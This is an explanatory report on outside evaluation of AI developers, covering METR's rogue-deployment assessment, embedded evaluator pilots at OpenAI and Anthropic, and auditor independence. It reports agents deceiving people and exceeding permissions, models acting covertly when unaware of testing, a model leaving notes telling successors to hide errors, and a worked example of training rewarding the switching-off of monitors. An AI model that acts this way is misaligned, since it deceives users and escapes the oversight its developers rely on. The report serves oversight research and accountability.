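The largest periodic assessment so far covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published it in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had described the plan to assess each company as a whole and then combine the results into a public report on the industry.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The exercise had five stages:

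1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
2. METR tested these models and some public ones, and collected incidents from published documents and from the companies.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
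4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment, but they had no right to approve or block it.

METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but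 varied in quality.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

No previous assessment had covered so many developers' internal models at once, and the companies could not block publication, which was an important advance. But METR did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account. Any participant could withdraw without the public finding out before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company did. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons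 between companies, so a customer cannot use the report to choose the safer supplier. METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these concessions.

Evaluators also spend a lot of effort getting permission to publish. In the online forum discussion *total research transparency would be nice*, someone who had just run a similar assessment complained that evaluators must justify in advance every piece of information they want to share.

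METR stated its conclusions in words and gave no probability that a rogue deployment would happen or succeed. One reader may take "plausibly" to mean a 10% chance and another a 60% chance. If the next report uses the same word, readers won't be able to tell from it whether the risk has doubled. Any estimate would be partly guesswork, but a range with the reasons for it would let governments compare one report with the next.

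The findings also went out of date quickly. METR published them on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended. A week before publication, the OpenAI agents that later attacked Hugging Face had begun leaving each other messages.

### Why testing only the final model fails

Developers and evaluators have mostly focused on testing models shortly before release. That was sensible when the public was the first to use a new model heavily. METR argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment, and later events have strengthened this argument. The Indian Express reports that by 5 November 2026, Anthropic had finished training three models that it had not released, the first of them in July. A test shortly before release would have come months too late to prevent any harm that such models did inside the company.

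Tests before release also depend on the company's cooperation and honesty. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to find a jailbreak that worked on everything it tried. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). In an earlier test of GPT-5, METR based part of its confidence that its results were not misleading on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Such answers are useful, but a company that wanted to mislead METR could have given the same ones.

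A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages where o3 considered whether it was in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Looking only for explicit statements that the model recognises a test would miss many cases. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model recognised a test in 6.5% of cases, but the model said so in only 0.8%.

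Apollo's conclusion that evaluators should assume test awareness always materially affects black-box results goes beyond its evidence. The o3 experiment involved one model, and when Anthropic suppressed test awareness in two of its own models, it found only some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo also has an interest in the conclusion, because it carries out evaluations that would benefit from deeper access. But a model that misbehaves nearly twice as often when it is not thinking about tests is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a clean result, and measuring that difference required the ability to edit the model's reasoning.

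The final model may also reveal less about its motives than earlier versions did. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) considers a model that secretly pursues its own goals. It can escape detection only if it avoids visible misbehaviour while people are watching and if evaluators cannot understand its reasoning. A checkpoint from the middle of training may be easier to read or less careful. Apollo is very uncertain how often this would happen, but considers it likely enough to justify three further checks:

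- Testing checkpoints from during training as well as the final one. A developer could start immediately by running an outsider's tests on its own checkpoints and returning the transcripts.
- Inspecting training data and the rewards the model received. This can show whether training repeatedly rewarded deception, which no test of the finished model can establish.
- Reviewing how the developer responded to warning signs. If staff see alarming reasoning and train the model on nicer-looking examples, each fix may be reasonable. After enough rounds they may have taught the model only to look good.

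UK AISI has described a different improvement, which is to test a model at intervals over its life. Evaluators would test the model when it beats the previous best during training, when the developer gives it important new tools, or when outside research makes its abilities easier to use. This would catch many dangerous changes in ability, but an evaluator who saw only outputs would still struggle to detect a model that behaves differently in tests.

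### What developers say about security and cost

Developers reply that every outsider with deep access is another way for secrets to leak. This is a serious objection. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator holding the weights of several companies' best models would be a far more attractive target.

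Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have secrets to protect. If a developer sees the questions in a private test, it can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test loses its value.

How well an evaluator can contain the risk of a leak depends on the kind of secret. Apollo separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits in a few sentences, such as a new training method. Evaluators can study bulk data on the developer's own computers, with strict limits on how much they can copy out. Technical barriers can't stop an evaluator from remembering a training method, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements and a small, carefully chosen team. A first inspection could use an old training run,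 or only the data from between two checkpoints that behave very differently. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss similar protections for remote evaluations by outsiders.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies, since $1 million for an AAL-2 audit is a tiny share of their revenue. Staff time may matter more, because the people who can answer an auditor's questions are often the people a launch depends on. When evaluators need the finished model, each day of testing can also delay the release. Assessments of training can take place during training, and company-wide assessments don't have to coincide with a launch.

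The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can complement but not replace internal safety work, because a company's own teams know its systems best. That is true, and it is also a reason to give outsiders access to those teams. A fair default, which Apollo also proposes, is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access the company used for its own tests, unless the company can show that they do not need it or that an alternative works as well.

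### How many records an evaluator has to read

Access to records is of limited use if the company chooses which ones to show. Suppose that agents misbehave in 1 of every 10,000 recorded runs. If an evaluator reads n runs chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad run is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

For n = 30,000 this is about 95%, so an evaluator who reads 30,000 random runs and finds nothing can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed is three divided by the rate to be ruled out, so ruling out a rate of one in a million would take three million runs.

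If about 1 run in 10,000 is bad, a random sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including a bad one. Even if all 500 are clean, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, or about 6,000 bad runs per million. If the company selected the 500, it may have picked clean runs, so the evaluator can confirm only that 500 clean runs exist.

The calculation also holds only if the reader recognises misconduct every time. A reader who misses half the cases needs 60,000 runs for the same confidence. Reading even 30,000 runs at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, so evaluators will use AI to screen them. They should first measure how often the AI misses bad runs that people have already identified.

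In a sound procedure, the company gives the evaluator a complete index of runs before the evaluator draws random numbers to choose a sample. The evaluator should compare the index with records of computing use, since a lot of unexplained computing suggests missing runs. The sample has to cover the whole company, because misconduct may be concentrated in a single project. Reading the runs that a monitoring system flagged is a good way to find problems quickly, but it cannot show how common they are.

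### Matching the check to the claim

Someone choosing a check should start by writing down the claim and what result would refute it. Nobody can audit "our AI is safe", so the company has to replace it with a narrower claim, such as those below.

| Safety claim | Suitable check | Access it cannot do without |
|---|---|---|
| "This model cannot give a novice useful help with a biological weapon" | Test before release | A version without safeguards, plus fine-tuning |
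| "Our safeguards block such requests" | Test before release, repeated after major changes | The exact configuration that customers will use |
| "Agents inside our company could not run for long without our knowledge" | Periodic company assessment | The best internal models, and details of how staff use and monitor them |
| "Training did not reward deception" | Embedded evaluation | Checkpoints, training data and a record of staff interventions |
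| "Agents misbehave in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs" | Embedded evaluation or AAL-2 audit | A complete index of runs, from which the evaluator selects |
| "We followed our safety framework before release" | AAL-2 audit | Decision records, original test results and interviews |
| "We have no undisclosed large training runs" | AAL-3 audit, once one is possible | A full account of the company's computing use |

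If a leading developer can support only one check at first, a periodic company assessment is probably the best choice, because it includes internal models and can show where to look more closely. For a company that releases its models soon after training and makes little use of them internally, testing before release covers more of the risk at a lower price. A government or large customer that must rely on one particular promise should ask for an audit of that promise, at a level that matches the harm a false promise would cause.

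## Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on much narrower terms. Terms like these heavily affect how far readers can rely on an embedded evaluation, and the company and the evaluators settle most of them before the evaluators have seen any evidence.

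The case for embedding evaluators is strongest for dangers that arise during training or internal use. In a September post, Apollo Research argued that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many researchers believe that permanent outside observers could have prevented it, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, which is possible but far from certain. Some of OpenAI's own staff saw signs of trouble in May, and the tests still resumed in July. Outsiders would have needed access to that test, and somebody at OpenAI would have had to act on their warning.

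### How an embedded evaluation should run

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or refute. Apollo warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, adds conditions on independence, access, publication and retaliation. Together, the two documents suggest a seven-step procedure, with each step guarding against a particular failure.

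1. Agree on the safety claims. Each claim should say which models and dates it covers and what evidence would refute it. Otherwise the company can dismiss a bad finding as off topic. OpenAI has itself written that the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim the test was designed to check. A company might offer only claims it expects to pass, so evaluators should be able to add their own. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from a policy research organisation, recommends covering at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and model alignment.
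2. Settle access. The Forum asks for the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees have when they carry out comparable risk assessments, except for customers' sensitive data. This stops the company from showing only evidence that favours it. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a non-profit, gives an example in TecnoAndroid's report: only training data and logs can show whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down.
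3. Choose the staff and protect secrets. No AI company should own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings, because an evaluator with something to lose may soften its conclusions. The Forum also wants several organisations with different expertise, so that one team's blind spot does not become everyone's. Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in the company from an evaluation, and shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. The company can reasonably screen for security risks, but should give written reasons for any rejection.
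4. Investigate, and ask for more access as questions arise. The Hugging Face investigators had planned only two days on site, and a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps, as Reuters reported. A team that had to name all its evidence in advance would have missed those transcripts. Evaluators also need to talk to staff privately.
5. Report. The evaluators should describe their methods, their access and what they could not check, along with any disagreements among themselves or with the company's staff. They should be able to go straight to the board, so that managers cannot filter bad news. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.
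6. Resolve redactions. The Forum would give the company a limited time to request them, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Without a time limit, a company could block a report just by never finishing its review. Influence can also be subtler. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they stood by the findings. Giving the board the first draft as well as the final one would let it see what had moved.
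7. Follow up. For each finding, the company should state what it will change and by when, and the evaluators should return to test the change. The Forum's protections against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding matter most at this stage, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle.

### From promises to contracts

Amodei made his offer on 12 September, in an essay that mainly argued for slower development of the most advanced models. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters. The Forum's letter cites supportive posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Later that month, six companies promised in the White House Accord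 to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but it did not specify how.

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The details of access and reporting were still under discussion.

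Faculty was an odd choice for a company that wanted to demonstrate independence. Its parent, Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, and the Forum's letter advises against this kind of commercial tie. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Faculty may still do rigorous work, but a critic of Anthropic would have little reason to accept a favourable report from a firm whose parent profits from the relationship.

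In October, Reuters reported that both AI companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that the companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The same two people said that both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

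Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those evaluators learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

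The reporting relies on unnamed people, but Anthropic confirmed an important part of it in its reply. A right to approve reports is a form of editorial control, which Amodei had said companies should not have. There is a reasonable case for checking a new evaluator's draft for factual mistakes, since outsiders can misread an unfamiliar system, but a right to comment is enough for that. A right of approval also lets the company block an accurate but embarrassing report, and it would apply to any evaluator the company has just chosen, possibly including Faculty.

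The ban on working at two companies at once lowers the risk of leaks, but with so few skilled evaluators, it would also make developers harder to compare. An evaluator could instead assign a separate team to each company and wait some months before moving anyone between teams.

Anthropic has since hosted METR's study of the company's research speed, and METR published a conclusion that critics could use against the company. This supports Anthropic's account of how it treats evaluators it already knows. The study's redactions also show how much a company can withhold while leaving the conclusion intact. METR was also investigating the breaches by Anthropic's models, according to Tom's Guide. Hassabis's support commits Google less than a signed agreement would, because it gives outsiders no terms to check.

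### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, Transluce, METR and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory that studies model behaviour. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The terms in the table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from reports by Zvi, ITPro (*OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*) and Mother Jones. A dash marks a term missing from these sources.

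| | Apollo | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Four claims about whether models undermine OpenAI's controls | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its tests and monitors missed | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training |
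| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December | — | — |
| Staff | Six | A team that OpenAI approves | — | Interpretability researchers |
| Access | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and records of how staff intervened in training | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
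| Contact with employees | People on a list that OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | — | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings |
| Publication and redaction | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | One report, on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Selected findings as the work progresses, with the same right of redaction |

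In reinforcement learning, a model trains by attempting tasks, and a scoring system rewards its better attempts. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, which gives it more freedom than a fixed list of questions would. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was smaller than METR had proposed in October. Finding no problems in that run would provide little evidence about OpenAI's other training runs.

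Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests detect the behaviour they are supposed to detect, not whether its models are safe. This is valuable because many of the company's other claims rely on those tests. But the agreement forbids Transluce to publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders cannot otherwise examine. The Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full, unredacted findings. It can press OpenAI to act on them if its members understand the evidence and are willing to confront the company.

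Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an outside check. Zvi compares it to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of its independence. Its researchers may well find problems that nobody else would, but their published findings don't amount to a verdict on OpenAI's safety.

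Apollo and Transluce have better terms than METR and Redwood had in an earlier pilot. METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system that summer, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI granted or refused.

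### What it would take to refute one of Apollo's claims

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models engage in subversion, meaning attempts to undermine the alignment and control mechanisms that apply to them or to their successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers must be able to make four claims with confidence:

- Training did not reward subversion.
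- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

The claim about tests is the hardest to settle with a good result. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood said it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings in which researchers test a model. The claim about training is easier to refute because it concerns past events that left records.

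According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that during training its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Those notes do not refute the claim by themselves, since a model can do things that nobody rewarded, but they are a reason to investigate. An evaluator would have to find out whether attempts with such notes scored better than attempts without them.

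Suppose a model makes ten attempts at one task. In two of them it switches off a monitor, which removes a time limit, and both attempts succeed. Two of the eight honest attempts also succeed. If a success scores one point and a failure scores zero, the average score is 0.4. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each attempt with the average for the same task, then make above-average behaviour more likely. The two subversive attempts score 0.6 above the average, while the honest ones score 0.15 below it on average, so training on this task pushes the model towards switching off monitors.

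An evaluator who found this pattern would compare checkpoints from before and after that part of training. If the later checkpoint switched off monitors much more often on new tasks, the reward would be the likely cause, though other changes in training could also explain the increase. The evaluator would also check the records of staff interventions to see whether anyone noticed and what they did. These checks require the transcripts, rewards and checkpoints, which OpenAI has agreed to provide for selected models.

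The two sides also have to agree how much evidence would refute the claim. A single bad task among a million technically does, but it may have had no effect on the model. A harder question is whether indirect encouragement counts. Training may reward a model for tricking the program that scores it, and the model may then try to trick its monitors too. Under a strict reading, the claim would still hold because training never rewarded an attack on the monitors themselves, but a useful version of the claim would cover indirect encouragement as well.

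The effect of a redaction on the conclusion depends on the finding. Suppose Apollo finds 40 tasks that rewarded subversion, and OpenAI redacts how they worked. Readers would know that the claim had failed, but they could not judge whether the fix covers similar tasks. If OpenAI also redacted the number, readers could not tell how serious the problem was. They would still have reason to believe the conclusion, since OpenAI would have a strong incentive to dispute it publicly if it were wrong.

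Redactions can more easily undermine a favourable conclusion. A reader who sees "we found none" with the sample size redacted cannot tell whether Apollo read 30,000 randomly chosen runs, which would be fairly strong evidence, or only 300. A company should therefore never be able to redact how many records an evaluator examined or how they were chosen, and neither fact seems likely to reveal a trade secret.

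Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team quietly removed a task that had taught a model to evade monitoring. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but an evaluator has to find the matching records before the pilot ends.

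### How the pilots compare with the promise

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Zvi welcomes the pilots and considers the partners credible, but he also concludes that the access doesn't match what Altman promised. He adds that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

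Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages on Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can select the staff whom Apollo interviews and withhold information on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which OpenAI contests, but Apollo's own account of its pilot supports the objection.)

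OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list and ask OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said evaluators would get deep access to the tools and models most relevant to the claims in question.

Ahmad's point is somewhat persuasive, because an evaluator checking how OpenAI rewarded one model does not need every employee's messages. The restrictions on conversations are harder to defend. The people most likely to know about a problem may not be on the company's list, and an employee cannot raise a concern privately if the evaluator has to tell OpenAI first. OpenAI could let any employee talk to the evaluators while keeping control over what the evaluators publish. It could also run Slack searches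 that the evaluators specify and give them the messages relevant to the claim.

A dispute over three dismissals makes private conversations even less likely. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account and says it remains committed to embedding outside assessors.

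The public evidence does not settle who is right, and both explanations could be true, since the employees may have broken a rule on sensitive information by telling evaluators something. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared searches of their personal phones. He has a stake in the dispute, but staff could reasonably conclude that speaking is risky even if OpenAI acted properly. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection for evaluators, but the employees who talk to them also need it. A written rule that no one can be punished for answering an embedded evaluator's questions in good faith would remove much of the uncertainty.

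Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". A kinder interpretation is that six weeks or four months of limited access is a sensible trial before a company opens more of its systems. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. If the next agreements still restrict evaluators to approved staff and selected records, Korbak's interpretation will be much more convincing.

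### Signs that an embedded evaluation has become a formality

Most of the warning signs would be visible in the published reports, or in what the company does after receiving them:

- The company chose every claim, and every claim passed. A report should say who proposed each one and which ones the company rejected.
- The report does not list refused requests. Transluce's promise to publish them is a good model.
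- The evaluators interviewed only people whom the company put forward. The number of interviews with staff whom the evaluators chose themselves would reveal this without naming anyone.
- The report contains nothing that the company had not already disclosed. This can happen once by luck, but is suspicious after several rounds.
- Redactions remove sample sizes, dates or the wording of the claim. None of these helps a competitor build a better model.
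- Publication comes after the company has replaced the models in question, when the findings can no longer affect how it uses them.
- No finding has ever delayed a training run, changed a safeguard or restricted how staff use a model.
- The company cites the evaluators' presence as evidence of safety before they have published any conclusions.
- The evaluator returns on the same restricted terms after reporting that those terms limited its work.

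## Keeping evaluators independent, funded and competent

An AI company usually chooses its own evaluator, decides what the evaluator may see, and can end the relationship after an unwelcome report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms".

### Four kinds of dependence

An evaluator can depend on a company for money, access, future work and its staff's careers. Removing one kind of dependence leaves the others in place, so each needs its own remedy.

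Financial ties are the most familiar threat to evaluators' independence. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns about evaluators that rely on one large client, own shares in it or earn bonuses linked to its results. It gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Faculty is in a similar position because its parent company, Accenture, has a joint business with Anthropic. Free services are a form of financial support too. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry used free credits from OpenAI to run a model from the same family that was involved in the attack.

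Somebody other than the company being evaluated should set the fee before work starts, and pay both the fee and the computing bill. The evaluator should sell the company nothing else. Shares are harder to deal with, because evaluators who used to work at AI companies often cannot sell theirs for some time. Assigning them to evaluate a competitor instead would give them a reason to be too harsh.

Refusing payment does not secure an evaluator the access it needs. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before release. It got four, although AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the shortfall, as NPR reported. Disclosure helps readers judge the result, but to get enough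 time, evaluators need minimum periods and access rights set by law or a binding contract, along with a public list of the requests that the company refused.

The prospect of future work can influence an evaluator even when no current fee is at stake. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC (2026) whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. A third party could remove much of the fear of losing business by appointing evaluators for several years and requiring published reasons for any early dismissal.

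The fourth kind of dependence is personal. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo describes embedded auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become their friends. He also says that auditors need access to people above all, so keeping them away from staff would not solve the problem. Evaluators can instead rotate team members, disclose their personal ties, keep them off evaluations of a recent employer and make them wait before taking a job at a company they have evaluated. Banning everyone with past ties would exclude many of the people who understand the technology.

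### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required certain plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

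These safeguards did not work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. They tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, which was less likely to attract the regulator's attention.

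The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly selected 233 plants for a four-part reform and left 240 under the old system.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
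3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or 80%, which implies a rate of about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the reformed system, so their incentives, rather than their characters, seem to explain most of the difference.

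Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

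### What carries over to AI

Professional rules may achieve little while the audited company still chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat's three-year limit was a form of auditor rotation, a common proposal, but it did not prevent widespread false reporting. The Gujarat trial also supports paying auditors enough to do honest work. For AI evaluators, the equivalent is often allowing enough time, since SecureBio, for example, had only four days.

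Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluations than for audits in Gujarat, where 42 firms were doing roughly the same job in the trial's first year. AI evaluators specialise, and only two or three may have the skills to check a particular claim about biology or training data. An independent body could still draw an evaluator at random from a shortlist for each claim. The company could object on security grounds, but would have to give that body its reasons.

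Rechecking an AI evaluation would be easier than rechecking a factory audit in one respect, because a saved checkpoint doesn't change between visits as a factory's emissions do. A second team could repeat a test exactly if the company kept the checkpoint and gave the team access. But a 20% recheck rate would be too low. Suppose each report has an independent 20% chance of a recheck that would expose a false result. A Gujarat team that falsified reports on 15 plants, the most it could audit in a year, would escape detection only 3.5% of the time (0.8^15). An AI evaluator that published three false reports a year would escape 51% of the time (0.8^3). Lowering that to 3.5% would require rechecking about two reports in three.

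Paying for accuracy transfers least well from pollution audits to AI evaluation. Pollution can be measured with standard instruments, but two honest AI evaluators can get very different results. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, differed greatly under different scoring rules. Paying evaluators when their results match another team's recheck could reward them for copying that team's method. It would be safer to pay them for finding deliberately planted faults, because the right answer is known.

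The fall in pollution depended on a regulator that could fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity. Few authorities have comparable power over an AI developer. More truthful AI audits might therefore better inform the public but have little effect on what companies do.

### Too few people, and suddenly more money

Funding grew quickly in 2026. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. Donors may pay commitments over several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the growth is still large. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round. Its investors will presumably want further growth, which could make large AI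 companies attractive customers.

Finding people may be harder. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. If five developers each hosted two teams the size of Apollo's at all times, the teams would need 60 people, more than METR's full-time staff, which CNBC puts at under 50. The teams would also need varied skills. Chiodo argues that an audit team should mirror the development team role by role, since a team can't audit work that none of its members understands.

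People from other safety fields can fill some of the gaps. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, worked on nuclear safety and later on AI evaluations for the UK government. He expects that people with the right expertise will usually have had some contact with the companies they check. Academics can also be evaluators. A practical way to train newcomers would be to have them repeat a finished evaluation on the same checkpoint, under supervision, and explain any differences in the results. This would also recheck the original evaluation.

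However, qualifications do not guarantee honesty. Gujarat required each four-person audit team to hold degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, but such teams still filed false reports.

### Who should pay

| Who pays | What speaks for it | How it goes wrong | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Quick to arrange; whoever creates the risk bears the cost | The company can replace an evaluator it dislikes | Early pilots; checks of narrow claims with fixed fees |
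| Philanthropy | No fee to lose; evaluators can pursue questions that nobody would buy | Donors lose interest or have their own stakes in AI | Research on new tests; investigations that companies don't want |
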